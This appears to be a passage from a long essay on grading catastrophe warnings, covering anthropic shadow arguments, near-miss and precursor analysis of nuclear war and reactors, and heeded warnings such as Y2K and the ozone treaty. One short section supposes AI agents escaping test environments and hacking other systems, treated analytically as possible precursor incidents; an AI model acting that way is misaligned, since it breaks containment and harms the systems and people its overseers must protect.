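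- Under the self-indication assumption, you should favour theories that make your own existence more likely, which tends to mean theories with more people in them.
- Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random pick from some group of observers, called the reference class. The difficulty is saying who belongs to the group.

Neither rule supports the shadow argument in simple cases. The essay *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* gives the example of a Cold War that carried either a 99% or a 10% risk of extinction, with each equally likely at the outset. Under both rules, survivors should favour the lower risk by 90 to one, because the chance of surviving was 90% at the lower risk and 1% at the higher.

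A small difference appears in slightly more complex cases. In the discussion of Thomas's paper, a commenter named Trammell worked through an example in which a world lasts at most three years and faces a yearly extinction risk of either 1/2 or 1/10, each equally likely. Somebody alive in the second year should put the chance of the higher risk at 36% under self-indication and 40% under self-sampling. Lukas Finnveden found a similar gap (36% against 38.5%) in a case with two planets that last at most two years. A full anthropic shadow would leave the figure at 50%, as if surviving the first year were no evidence about the risk. Trammell attributes the remaining difference to the doomsday argument, a separate and much older puzzle, which holds that finding yourself early in history is evidence that history will be short.

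The best case for a full correction assumes many inhabited planets and an unusual reference class. However dangerous the universe is, a few planets out of a great many will last as long as ours. If you think of yourself as a random pick from only those observers at our stage of their planet's history, you were bound to find a long record of survival, so that record is no evidence of how dangerous the universe is. Earth is then like one of David's centenarians. The first row of the table drops out, and Jack should raise his estimate from 1/11 to 1/2 after all.

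But this group leaves out everyone who lived before the danger struck, and that exclusion is difficult to justify except by the result it gives. Finnveden called it "a pretty wild reference class to just assume," and neither he nor Trammell could find an argument for it in *Anthropic Shadow*. The writer Scott Alexander was more tolerant, since every theory in this area has strange implications. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of reference class makes no real difference as long as the class is large enough for the question. If they are right, a class that excludes the dead planets looks too small for a question about how often planets die.

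Nobody appears to have published a direct answer to Thomas in 2025 or 2026, but the older view persists. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) states that life's survival on Earth allows no "meaningful deductions" about how likely it was to survive. Yet it then makes a reasonable deduction of this kind, calling life "rather resilient" because it came through several mass extinctions and, on that basis, assuming a 10% chance of extinction at each stage.

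Thomas seems to have the stronger argument. But confident people have often been wrong about anthropic reasoning, so it is worth asking how much would change if he were mistaken.

### How big the correction could be

Our own survival usually doesn't distort the record much, even for extinction. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the 200,000 years that our species has existed to estimate that natural causes probably have less than a 1 in 87,000 chance of ending it in any given year. When they allowed for the possibility that only long-lived species produce scientists, that limit rose to about 1 in 53,000 at worst, assuming the ability to do science arises from a single chance event.

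The correction stays small because scientists in very dangerous worlds would mostly look back on a short history, and ours is long. If species typically died out after 1,000 years, for example, the few that ever developed science would mostly have done so within about 1,000 years. The correction becomes severe only if science needs a fixed and very long time to develop, with almost no variation due to chance, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider implausible.

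A similar comparison is possible for cosmic disasters that would destroy the Earth. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) avoided relying on our survival by using the date the Earth formed. If such disasters were frequent, observers would be unlikely to find themselves on a planet that formed as late as ours. They concluded with 95% confidence that these disasters happen less than once every 2.5 billion years on average. Thomas counts survival as ordinary evidence and gets 4.5 billion years, which is also reassuring.

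For the catastrophes that most warners talk about, the correction is very small, because most of them would leave survivors. By the formula in *Anthropic Shadow*, the true chance of an event is at most 1/Q times the survivors' estimate, where Q is the chance that humanity survives the event. The correction can therefore double an estimate only if the event would kill everyone at least half the time. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* reports a 2008 survey of conference participants that allows a rough estimate of Q for pandemics. The median answers gave a 5% chance of a natural pandemic that kills more than a billion people before 2100 and a 0.05% chance of one that causes extinction. For engineered pandemics, the figures were 10% and 2%. For nuclear war, survey figures cited by Rethink Priorities imply that a war with a million deaths is about 35 times as likely as one that causes human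 extinction.

| Event | Implied Q | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano in the example from Ćirković and colleagues | 0.1 | 5.5 times |
| Engineered pandemic with over a billion deaths | 0.8 | 1.2 times |
| Nuclear war with over a million deaths | 0.97 | At most 1.03 times |
| Natural pandemic with over a billion deaths | 0.99 | 1.01 times |

So a yearly estimate of 1% for nuclear war would rise to 1.03%, a trivial change compared with the tenfold disagreements among forecasters. Someone who believes in the shadow could argue for a larger correction by counting people instead of worlds. If a war in 1962 had left today's world with half its population, a randomly chosen person would be half as likely to have that war in their past, and the correction could reach a factor of two. For a war that killed ten million people, the correction would be well under 1%.

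### What a warner can and cannot claim

People use the anthropic shadow to defend warnings of catastrophes that haven't happened. *we live in the luckiest timeline*, a forum essay, says that we can draw "basically zero insight" about existential risk from having survived, and counts the Cuban missile crisis among the dangers we were bound to get through. *nuclear fine tuning how many worlds have been destroyed* argues that the years without nuclear war mislead us and that close calls are a better guide. Close calls may well be informative, but the years without war are evidence too. If nuclear wars had been common since 1945, most would have left survivors, and we would be living in the aftermath. Someone who has insisted for decades on a 10% yearly risk of nuclear war therefore can't explain away its absence by saying that nobody survives to observe the worlds where it happened.

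The shadow can also be used to justify new warnings. In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) argues that if luck has hidden the true danger from us, a sterilising catastrophe may be long overdue, and a small human action could set off something like runaway global warming. If Thomas is right, this argument loses its premise, and a warning about runaway warming has to rest on climate science.

The theory matters most for warnings of certain extinction, where Q is zero. Before the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, began operating in 2009, some people feared that it would destroy the Earth. On the strong version of the shadow, its years of harmless running are no evidence of safety, since nobody would have been left to report a disaster. On Thomas's view, those years are ordinary evidence of safety, and anyone who said the machine was certain to destroy us was wrong.

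Critics of these warnings can also misuse humanity's survival as evidence. Our survival so far is a good reason to think that asteroids and volcanoes are unlikely to cause our extinction, since our ancestors faced them too. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say they can offer no such guarantee for nuclear or biological warfare. Nuclear weapons have existed for only the last 81 of humanity's 200,000 years. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, adds that for unprecedented developments researchers must often rely mainly on experts' subjective judgements.

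## Near misses and precursor events

Counting the years without nuclear war gives 1962 the same weight as any other year, although the Cuban missile crisis made it far more dangerous than most. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman compares each year to a coin toss that has so far always come up tails, meaning no nuclear war. The unbroken run of tails doesn't show whether the coin sometimes teetered on its edge before it fell, which would be a reason to worry.

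Near misses are events that could have become catastrophes but did not. Engineers also study precursor events, which are observable steps on a path to catastrophe, and use them to estimate how likely the whole path is to occur.

Hellman gives the example of Concorde, which had never crashed before July 2000. That month, a tyre burst on one of the aircraft, pieces of it ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire and the aircraft came down. The first two steps had happened before. Concorde's tyres failed 10 to 100 times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures punctured a tank. Engineers could have estimated the likelihood of the other two steps from fuel leaks on other aircraft, and Hellman thinks the fleet might have been grounded in time if they had.

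Concorde's tyre failures are easier to recognise as a warning after the crash. Concordes had also lost pieces of rudder in flight, and a 1998 review found 55 engine faults that counted as significant risks. An analyst in 1999 would have had to worry about all of these problems, though only the tyres went on to bring down an aircraft.

### Hellman's estimate, step by step

An analyst can estimate the risk of a catastrophe from precursor events by counting how often the first step happens, estimating the chance that each step leads to the next, and multiplying these numbers. Hellman did this in 2008 for a nuclear war over Cuba, and *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a Stanford University handout for his students, gives the figures.

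| Step | Estimate | Basis | Yearly probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could start a crisis over Cuba | 6% a year | Three cases in 50 years | 6% |
| A major crisis follows | 1 in 3 | One of the three cases | 2% |
| Somebody uses a nuclear weapon | 10–50% | Opinions of people involved in 1962 | 0.2–1% |
| Full-scale nuclear war follows | 10–50% | Judgment | 0.02–0.5% |

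The three cases were the American missiles deployed in Turkey from 1961, which helped cause the Cuban missile crisis of 1962; President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again; and American plans for missile defences in Eastern Europe.

The first two rows contain less evidence than they seem to. Three cases in 50 years, one of which became a crisis, amount to one crisis in 50 years, or 2% a year. The result would have been the same if Hellman had found ten cases and one had become a crisis. With only one crisis, the usual 95% range for the underlying rate is wide, from about 0.05% to 11% a year. Hellman has since merged the two steps into a single estimate of how often major crises occur, arguing that fewer parameters leave less room for error and unconscious bias.

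Hellman calls his result a lower bound because it covers only one route to war. Other routes must add some risk. But by his own count, the Cuban crisis is the only one of its severity since 1955, so the observed rate for all routes is one in 66 years, or 1.5% a year. That is no higher than his figure for Cuba alone, because he chose the route on which the only such crisis had already happened.

All of the 25-fold spread in the final estimate comes from the last two rows, which concern steps that nobody has observed. For the third row, Hellman considered Kennedy's estimate of one in three to even odds and Bundy's estimate of 1%. Another adviser had seen no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman set the low answers aside because the Americans had not known that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes and had given little thought to whether the Soviets had battlefield nuclear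 weapons on the island.

This is a good reason to think that Bundy was too calm. But the Americans were also unaware of some reassuring facts. According to the same handout, the Soviet leadership had sent its commander in Cuba instructions that barred him from using any nuclear weapons. If Hellman had kept Bundy's 1% as the bottom of his range, his lowest figure for full-scale war would have been 0.002% a year instead of 0.02%. (His later chapter recalls that the original range did start at 1%, but with the other steps as they stand, only 10% produces the published result.)

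The fourth step may make the estimate two to ten times too low. Kennedy told the families of White House staff to leave Washington or stay near a telephone, which suggests that by "war" he meant full-scale nuclear war. If so, the third row already gives the risk of full-scale war, and the fourth step is unnecessary. Hellman included the fourth step to avoid looking alarmist.

### How a nuclear regulator counts precursors

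The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used a similar method on reactors since 1979, with far better data. American plants must report every failure of a safety function, and the NRC keeps inspectors permanently on site. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes compliance as virtually absolute.

For the first study, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) screened about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, examined 529 in detail, and kept 169 as precursors. For each precursor they drew an event tree, a diagram that starts with a fault and branches at every safety system according to whether that system works.

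Cooke, Ross and Stern (2011) work through one of these cases in *Precursor Analysis for Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling*. The Dresden 1 reactor in Illinois ran for 360 hours with failed sensors that should have shut it down if water ran low. The analysts expected such low water about 0.56 times a year, which gives a 2.3% chance over those 360 hours. Low water would then have led to severe core damage if the operator missed the problem (0.5%), or noticed it but found that the emergency condenser did not work (about another 0.5%). The chance that this precursor would have ended in severe core damage was therefore 2.3% times 1%, or about 1 in 4,400.

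Minarick and Kukielka used these probabilities to estimate the rate of severe core damage in American reactors at 1.7 to 4.5 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which used theoretical models of a plant's systems and components, had put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The estimate from precursors was roughly 30 to 90 times higher, and a later NRC document describes the 1982 report as controversial for that reason.

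For many individual faults and system failures, the two studies agreed to within a factor of ten. Much of the gap came from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, which alone accounted for about half of the 1982 estimate. In a preface, the director of the centre that did the work asked whether anyone could say if such an accident should have been expected once every 4 years or once every 100. He thought the estimate could be two or three times too low, or as much as 100 times too high.

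The same method gave 1.6 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years for 1980 and 1981, about one-fourteenth of Sattison's central figure for the earlier period. Leaving out Three Mile Island would only halve the earlier estimate, so something else explains most of the fall. Sattison credits more reliable systems and added protection, though two years is short and the estimates are rough.

American power reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another accident of this kind. We would expect about nine at the rate estimated for the 1970s, but fewer than one at the rate for 1980–81, which gives a roughly even chance of none. The 1970s estimate would therefore have been a poor forecast, but it may still have been right about the 1970s, since plants changed a great deal after Three Mile Island and the 1982 report predicted that those changes would cut the risk.

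*Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* compares four ways of turning precursors into an accident rate, and notes that simply adding up their probabilities gives too high a rate. One reason is that analysts can count the same failure twice, once as an event and again in the failure rates they use to judge other events.

According to its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, the NRC counts a fault as a precursor if it raised the chance of core damage by at least one in a million, and calls it "significant" if the increase was at least one in 1,000. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists ten precursors for 2024 and 74 for the decade from 2015, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began. Counting incidents alone would not show that two of the 74, both losses of outside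 power, account for about 65% of the decade's total risk.

Analysts of nuclear war lack most of what lets reactor analysts estimate risk from near misses. Reactors resemble one another, and staff test their pumps and generators regularly, but nobody can test a president's response to a false alarm several hundred times. A pump also either works or doesn't, whereas Hellman admits that crises can have any degree of severity and that their outcomes depend on human decisions.

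### Sixty incidents without an agreed severity

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, collected 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war, perhaps the largest such list at the time. The list includes the Cuban missile crisis, false alarms in warning systems, accidents with weapons, and the one actual nuclear war, the Second World War. The incidents fit into a model of 14 scenarios with two main branches, in which a state strikes first either deliberately or because it wrongly believes that it is already under attack.

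Baum and colleagues built the model but refused to put probabilities into it. Doing so would require judging how close each incident came to war, and they said that experts disagree about this and that any figures would involve "considerable guesswork." Baum and Barrett had earlier helped build a model that did include probabilities, but for only one route, war between the United States and Russia through false alarms. Rethink Priorities took the 0.9% a year in its average from that model. The model also needs a probability that leaders would launch their missiles in response to a false alarm, which has never happened.

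The list still implies some limits. Excluding the Second World War, it contains about 60 incidents over about 73 years, and we can suppose that these incidents had some average chance of ending in nuclear war.

| Average chance of war per incident | Implied yearly probability | Chance that none led to nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 4% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 94% |

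An average of 10% is nearly impossible to reconcile with what happened, and 5% is doubtful. The record barely helps distinguish 1% from 0.1%, and the years without war leave the same tenfold gap unresolved.

Finding more incidents would not change the upper limit on the yearly risk of nuclear war. If historians doubled the list to 120, the highest plausible average chance that an incident leads to war would fall by half, but the number of incidents per year would double. The length of the list shows only that dangerous situations are common, though warners often present it as evidence of the risk. The same list shows that no incident since the Second World War has led to nuclear war. To learn more about the risk, an analyst has to examine what stopped the incidents from escalating.

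### The dispute over how close they came

Baum and colleagues cite two reviews that reach opposite conclusions. *Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 report from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that many incidents came quite close to nuclear use. One of its writers, the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas, has argued more generally that luck as well as good management explains why nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Bruno Tertrais, a French nuclear strategy specialist, replied in 2017 that no incident since the Second World War had come close. He credits careful leaders and effective safeguards.

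The best-known near miss shows why it is hard to settle how close an event came to catastrophe. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In some accounts, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to ready the torpedo, and only the refusal of another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, prevented a launch. In others, Arkhipov helped calm an angry captain, and the submarine never came close to firing. Both versions rest on people's recollections, decades later, of a few minutes in an overheated submarine.

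Hellman suggests that, if the first version is correct, a chance of about 25% would be reasonable, because one of the two officers wanted to use the weapon. He reasons similarly about a confrontation at Pristina airport in Kosovo in 1999, when a British general refused an American general's order that might have led to fighting with Russian troops. Hellman's first estimate there is 50%, because one of the two generals was willing to take the risk. But two men in one incident are not a representative sample. We also remember these incidents because somebody disagreed, and the books leave out captains who surfaced without an argument.

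Such judgments can change a lot because there is so little to constrain them. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) wrote that the world had been playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and was now playing once for every year of the war, a rise in risk from about 1% a year to about 17%. The war went on for at least three more years, and nobody used a nuclear weapon. At 17% a year, the chance of three years without nuclear use was 58%, so the outcome is consistent with the estimate but only weakly tests it.

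It helps to separate luck from judgment within an incident. On the same day as the B-59 confrontation, an American U-2 spy plane strayed over the Soviet Union. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters with nuclear-armed missiles took off to protect it. The two groups of fighters never met, mostly by luck. Soviet forces also shot down a U-2 over Cuba that day. Four days earlier, Kennedy and his advisers had agreed to attack any missile site that shot down a U-2, but Kennedy held back. His restraint was a matter of judgment, so it is evidence for Tertrais's view. It is weaker evidence about the next crisis, because somebody else will be president.

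Part of the disagreement may be about the word "close." If the Cuban crisis had a 3% chance of ending in nuclear war, one person could deny that it came close because war was unlikely, while another could call it terrifyingly close because hundreds of millions of people would have died. Nobody can say how far apart the two sides are until both state probabilities. If even a 1% chance counts as "close," Tertrais's claim looks too strong for 1962, since one of the calmest participants estimated the chance of war at 1%.

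War games might give some independent evidence. Hellman would like more of them declassified, and cites one from 2018 that ended in "global nuclear war," according to the American general in charge of nuclear forces. But the designers often want to find out what happens when things go wrong, and the players know that nobody will die. A count of games that ended badly would probably exaggerate the risk, though nobody knows by how much.

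### How people read near misses

Experts disagree about near misses but agree that they deserve attention, while most people seem to find them reassuring. The decision researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants to assess the manager of a fictional space mission. All participants read about the same decisions, but some were told that the mission succeeded, some that it failed, and some that it succeeded only through good luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed.

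In a second task, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm that might wreck it. Reading that the rover had come through earlier storms made the risk feel smaller and made participants more willing to drive on, although everyone saw the same probability of failure.

An earlier escape gave participants in the rover task no new information, because they already knew the odds. Since we don't know the odds of nuclear war, each crisis that ends peacefully should lower our estimate a little. But it is a mistake to treat a lucky escape as though nothing had gone wrong, because that ignores the evidence that a dangerous situation arose. People who grade warners can make this mistake too, if they count every near miss as a failed prediction.

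### AI agents outside their test environments

Suppose AI agents escaped a developer's test environment and hacked other systems. These incidents would be most relevant to warnings that developers will struggle to contain capable systems and that such systems will take harmful actions nobody requested. They would be much less relevant to warnings of human extinction, which would require many further steps. To treat the incidents as precursors, an analyst would have to describe a path to a specified catastrophe, show which step each incident completed, and say which safeguards remained and how often those fail. The analyst would also need to know how many times agents had run in similar conditions without escaping, and whether testers had turned off protections that ordinary users would have had. One escape in a hundred runs would indicate a much higher risk than one in a hundred million.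 Companies that choose what to disclose can't supply a count as reliable as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, because the law requires nuclear plants to report incidents and inspectors check the reports.

### Rules for counting

The experience with reactors suggests several rules for anyone who wants to use near misses to grade warnings.

1. Define the catastrophe first. Cooke and colleagues, who proposed a precursor programme for offshore drilling after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, make this the first step in setting up the reporting system. A list of nuclear incidents needs to say whether it concerns the use of one weapon or a full-scale war.
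2. Decide what counts as a precursor before looking at the incidents, and then leave the definition alone. NRC analysts found 63 precursors for 1987, but a new threshold that year removed 30 of them from the main count. Sattison concludes that changes in criteria and models make it inappropriate to read an overall risk trend from the programme's reports.
3. Record the occasions on which nothing went wrong. Concorde's burst tyres were alarming only in comparison with the number of flights and the record of other aircraft.
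4. Give each incident its own probability of escalation, with a range. The people who estimate it should not be the people who chose the incidents, and they should include some who think the danger is small.
5. Make reporting compulsory where possible, and don't punish people for what they report. Cooke and colleagues found that the punitive inspection system for offshore rigs discouraged operators from reporting faults they had discovered by accident.
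6. Keep the original estimate when new facts come out, and publish the revised one beside it. Americans learned about the Soviet torpedoes only in 2002, 40 years after the crisis. A grader who used that knowledge to mark down Bundy's 1% would be blaming him for missing something that no American knew at the time.

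## Warnings that were heeded

Because of the prevention paradox, a warning that people heeded can look just like a false alarm. The essay *Prediction Fallacy* (2024) gives an example. A doctor told Julie that her blood pressure would keep rising unless she ate better and exercised. She did both, and her blood pressure is now fine, so she decides that the doctor was wrong and that she can stop.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and credit a warning that made no difference. If Julie's blood pressure was never going to rise, she would have the same good reading, and the doctor could still take credit for it.

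In *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985), the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used the term "prevention paradox" for measures that do a population a lot of good but offer little to each person who takes part. John, in *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, mentions minimum alcohol prices and routine statins, which slightly lower a small risk for a very large number of people. The paradox discussed here is instead about what anyone can learn from prevention afterwards.

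### A prophecy made to fail

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that people who mock failed warnings misunderstand the purpose of warnings. "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming," he wrote, and it would be "the height of injustice" to deride the alarmists later because things turned out well. The passage appears in *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books. A fuller version, in Dupuy's *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* (2020), adds that the alarmists' blunder may be their merit.

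The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy points out that a prophet of doom succeeds only by turning out to be a false prophet. The prophet claims to know the one future that will actually happen, so he is wrong if people heed his warning and prevent it. France's road traffic service, Bison Futé, avoids this problem by announcing how bad the roads would be if drivers kept to their plans. It has made no error if they leave earlier and the roads stay clear.

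Dupuy still sees a use for prophecy, because he thinks people don't believe in a catastrophe that is merely possible, even when they have every reason to expect it. Successful prevention makes this worse because, as Dupuy argues in *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, a disaster that never happens goes on seeming impossible, so the effort to prevent it looks useless in retrospect. He wants people to treat the future as fixed and look for a prediction that will still be true after everyone has reacted to it. Predicting that a catastrophe is certain would fail, because people would act to stop it. He proposes instead to announce a catastrophe that people will prevent "barring an accident," where the accident's probability is tiny but never zero. The remaining danger then keeps people careful enough to keep it small.

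This may be good advice for staying vigilant, but it is nearly impossible to grade. Decades of peace would be consistent with a tiny probability of an accident, and so would a war, since the war could be that accident. In his 2020 essay, Dupuy also denies that the weight he gives to the catastrophe is a probability, which rules out scoring it.

In a 2020 essay, Dupuy attacks the French "collapsologists" for announcing that doom is certain. One of them, Yves Cochet, wrote that globalised society was certain to collapse around 2030 and that people could alter its course only marginally. Dupuy objects that anyone who believes this will stop trying. But Cochet's claim has one advantage for a grader, because if he says that action can hardly matter, he can't later say that it prevented the collapse if society is still intact in 2035.

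The obvious objection to Jonas is that his argument excuses every false alarm, whether it comes from Julie's doctor or a quack. In *Le principe de précaution n'est pas un catastrophisme*, Godard (2006) examines catastrophist positions, especially those of Jonas and Dupuy, and finds them internally inconsistent. He also criticises people who look only at the potential damage and give equal weight to every unrefuted hypothesis.

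Jonas's defence works only if people did what the warning asked and if their response was enough to make the difference. Many climate warnings fail the first condition. David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University collected 79 predictions of climate-caused apocalypse made since 1970. According to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), 48 of them had passed their dates by the end of 2020, and all 48 were wrong. About 43% of the full set mentioned no uncertainty about the date. The average prediction made before 2000 put the apocalypse 22 years away, and the average later one put it 21 years away. Global emissions rose in most of those years, so these forecasters can't say that the world listened. (Some of them may have set a deadline for action, which is harder to refute than a date for the disaster, since the damage could already be unavoidable without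 being visible.)

### The Year 2000 problem

Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. By the late 1990s, people were predicting failures in everything from payrolls to lifts, and a few expected the end of civilisation. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) puts worldwide spending on repairs at up to $500 billion. Almost nothing went wrong, and the most serious failure reported from Australia or New Zealand in the first hour of 2000 was a bus ticket machine with the wrong date.

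The calm in countries that had paid for repairs is uninformative, because both explanations predict it. If the danger was real, the repairs worked, and if it was imaginary, nobody needed them. Countries that had done little are a much better test, since only a false alarm would leave them unharmed. (The 1976 American swine flu programme allows a similar comparison, because most Americans never had the vaccine and no epidemic followed.)

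John Quiggin, an economist who had publicly doubted the danger of the Y2K bug before 2000, compared prepared and unprepared countries in detail. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and confined its work to critical systems. Eastern Europe and most poorer countries ignored the bug almost entirely. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year, and the American and Australian governments planned to evacuate non-essential embassy staff from some unprepared countries. The unprepared countries came through about as well as everyone else. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows had noticed the same thing within weeks. Meadows (2000) concluded that the bug had been "just an amusing millennial panic", because the lights stayed on and the trains ran when midnight passed through Asia and Russia.

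Defenders of the repairs replied that the unprepared countries depended less on computers. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that countries with older systems should have suffered most, because the fault was supposed to be worst in old programs.

Guenier (2000), in *Y2K aftermath*, attributed the escape of unprepared companies to luck and compared the spending on preparation to fire insurance. Luck can't easily explain the escape of thousands of companies. If 1,000 unprepared organisations had each faced an independent 1% chance of a serious failure, the chance of all of them escaping would have been about 1 in 23,000. The insurance comparison is a better argument, but it concerns whether the spending was sensible beforehand, not whether the warnings were accurate.

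The claim that everyone shared the repairs is harder to dismiss. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* says that software patches went out worldwide and protected people who had done nothing themselves. If so, Italy wasn't a fully untreated case, because it received patches from abroad. Quiggin answers that the standard warning was that engineers had to check huge numbers of individual devices, and a patch written in America could not have checked an Italian lift. He adds that if Italy could safely rely on other people's work, Australia could have done so too, instead of spending an estimated A$12 billion. This second answer doesn't show that every country could have done nothing, since somebody had to write the patches, but it is a good objection to spending on that scale.

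Evidence was also available before 2000. The consultancy Gartner Group had estimated that 35% of the failures would occur during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so Quiggin argues that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

Italy did work on its critical systems, however, so the comparison shows how little the extra spending achieved, but not what would have happened without any repairs. In the discussion under Quiggin's later essay *Y2K*, a software engineer recalled finding faults that would have affected pathology services for millions of patients in Queensland. Quiggin agrees that critical systems needed attention.

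The Y2K warnings deserve different grades. The warning that some important systems would fail unless somebody repaired them was probably right, but the predictions of collapse were wrong. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American effort, said in January 2000 that the world as we knew it would have ended if all work had stopped two years earlier. That is hard to reconcile with the experience of Italy, which had hardly begun by then and still avoided collapse.

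We might know more if governments had seriously evaluated the costs and benefits of the repairs. Quiggin found no such evaluation anywhere, only a 17-page official report in Australia and one of about 30 pages in the United States. Few officials had a reason to investigate. Anyone who had argued for waiting and fixing faults as they appeared would have been blamed for a breakdown, while those who overspent could always say the repairs had prevented one.

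### The ozone layer without a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects living things from ultraviolet light. The ozone layer thinned, but governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, later amendments phased out nearly all production, and the layer did not collapse.

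All countries share one atmosphere, so none can serve as the untreated case. Scientists have instead simulated the "world avoided," in which nobody restricts CFCs. Newman, Oman and colleagues did this in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009), assuming that production would have grown by 3% a year. In their model, 17% of the world's ozone is gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. By 2060, skin-burning ultraviolet radiation has more than doubled during summer in the northern mid-latitudes.

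The figure for 2065 depends heavily on the assumed growth, which would multiply yearly production by about ten between 1987 and 2065. Governments and companies might have cut back without a treaty once the damage became obvious. A later simulation is less speculative because it ends much sooner. Chipperfield and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, found that without the treaty the Antarctic ozone hole would have been 40% larger by 2013 and a deep hole would have opened over the Arctic in 2011.

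These simulations are more convincing than a warner's own claim to have prevented a catastrophe, because scientists can test the chemistry against observations. Measurements from aircraft over Antarctica in 1987 showed that ozone was low where reactive chlorine was high. Modellers can also run the same model with actual emissions and compare the result with measured ozone. For the Year 2000 problem, the nearest equivalent was to set a system's clock forward and see what failed. Engineers did this at individual power plants, but nobody could do it for a whole economy.

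### Old climate projections with the right emissions

Climate projections raise a milder version of the same problem. A modeller has to estimate how much greenhouse gas people will emit and how much the planet will warm in response. If emissions turn out lower than assumed, because of policy or for any other reason, the projected temperature will be too high even if the physics was right.

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues tested 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. They first compared projected warming with observed warming, and 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with the observations. They then compared the warming per unit of "forcing," the change in the planet's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. This measures how well each model would have done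 with the right inputs. On that test, 14 of the 17 were consistent.

Heeding one warning can make another look exaggerated. The best-known example is the global warming projection that James Hansen published in 1988. Its middle scenario showed warming about 50% faster than what followed. Much of the error came from assuming more methane and CFCs than there turned out to be. CFCs are strong greenhouse gases, so the Montreal Protocol, which restricted them to protect the ozone layer, also helped to keep warming below Hansen's projection.

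A forecaster who chooses when to apply a correction like this can use it as an excuse. Hausfather and colleagues applied the same one to every projection, including those that already looked accurate. The first score still matters, since a government planning sea walls needs to know how warm it will get, and a bad guess about emissions is as harmful to that plan as bad physics. A good record of predicting temperatures also doesn't vindicate the apocalyptic forecasts that Rode and Fischbeck collected. Fischbeck says the trouble is often the leap from a climate event to its consequences for people, who can adapt.

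### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Comparisons and models help after the event. An older theoretical question is whether a public forecast can ever be accurate if people react to it. Two papers from 1954 concluded that it can. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, considered forecasts of prices. *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*, by Herbert Simon, considered polls that might draw voters toward the leader or the underdog.

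Their argument is easiest to see with a single probability. Let q be the published probability of a disaster and f(q) the true probability once people have heard the forecast. The forecast is accurate if f(q) = q, which makes q a fixed point of f. The true risk can't be below a published 0% or above a published 100%. So if the true risk changes without sudden jumps as the published number rises, the two must be equal for at least one published number.

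Suppose the risk falls with the published number according to

f(q) = 0.4(1 − 2q)

for any q up to 50%, and is zero beyond that. A forecaster who says nothing alarming leaves the risk at 40%. If she publishes that 40%, people take precautions and the risk falls to 0.4 × (1 − 0.8), or 8%. If she corrects her forecast to 8%, people relax and the risk rises to about 34%. Publishing 34% brings it down to 13%, and publishing 13% brings it back to 30%. To find the number that stays true, set q = 0.4 − 0.8q, which gives q = 0.4/1.8, or about 22%.

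| Published probability | True risk once people react | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0.400 |
| 22% | 22% | 0.173 |
| 31% | 15% | 0.154 |
| 40% | 8% | 0.176 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.250 |

Only the 22% forecast would be well calibrated if the situation arose many times, but the public is much safer after hearing 40%, and safest after hearing 50%. The Brier score is best at a forecast of about 31%, which is twice the resulting risk, because lowering the risk also makes the outcome easier to predict. The score normally rewards honest forecasts, but this depends on the forecast not affecting the event.

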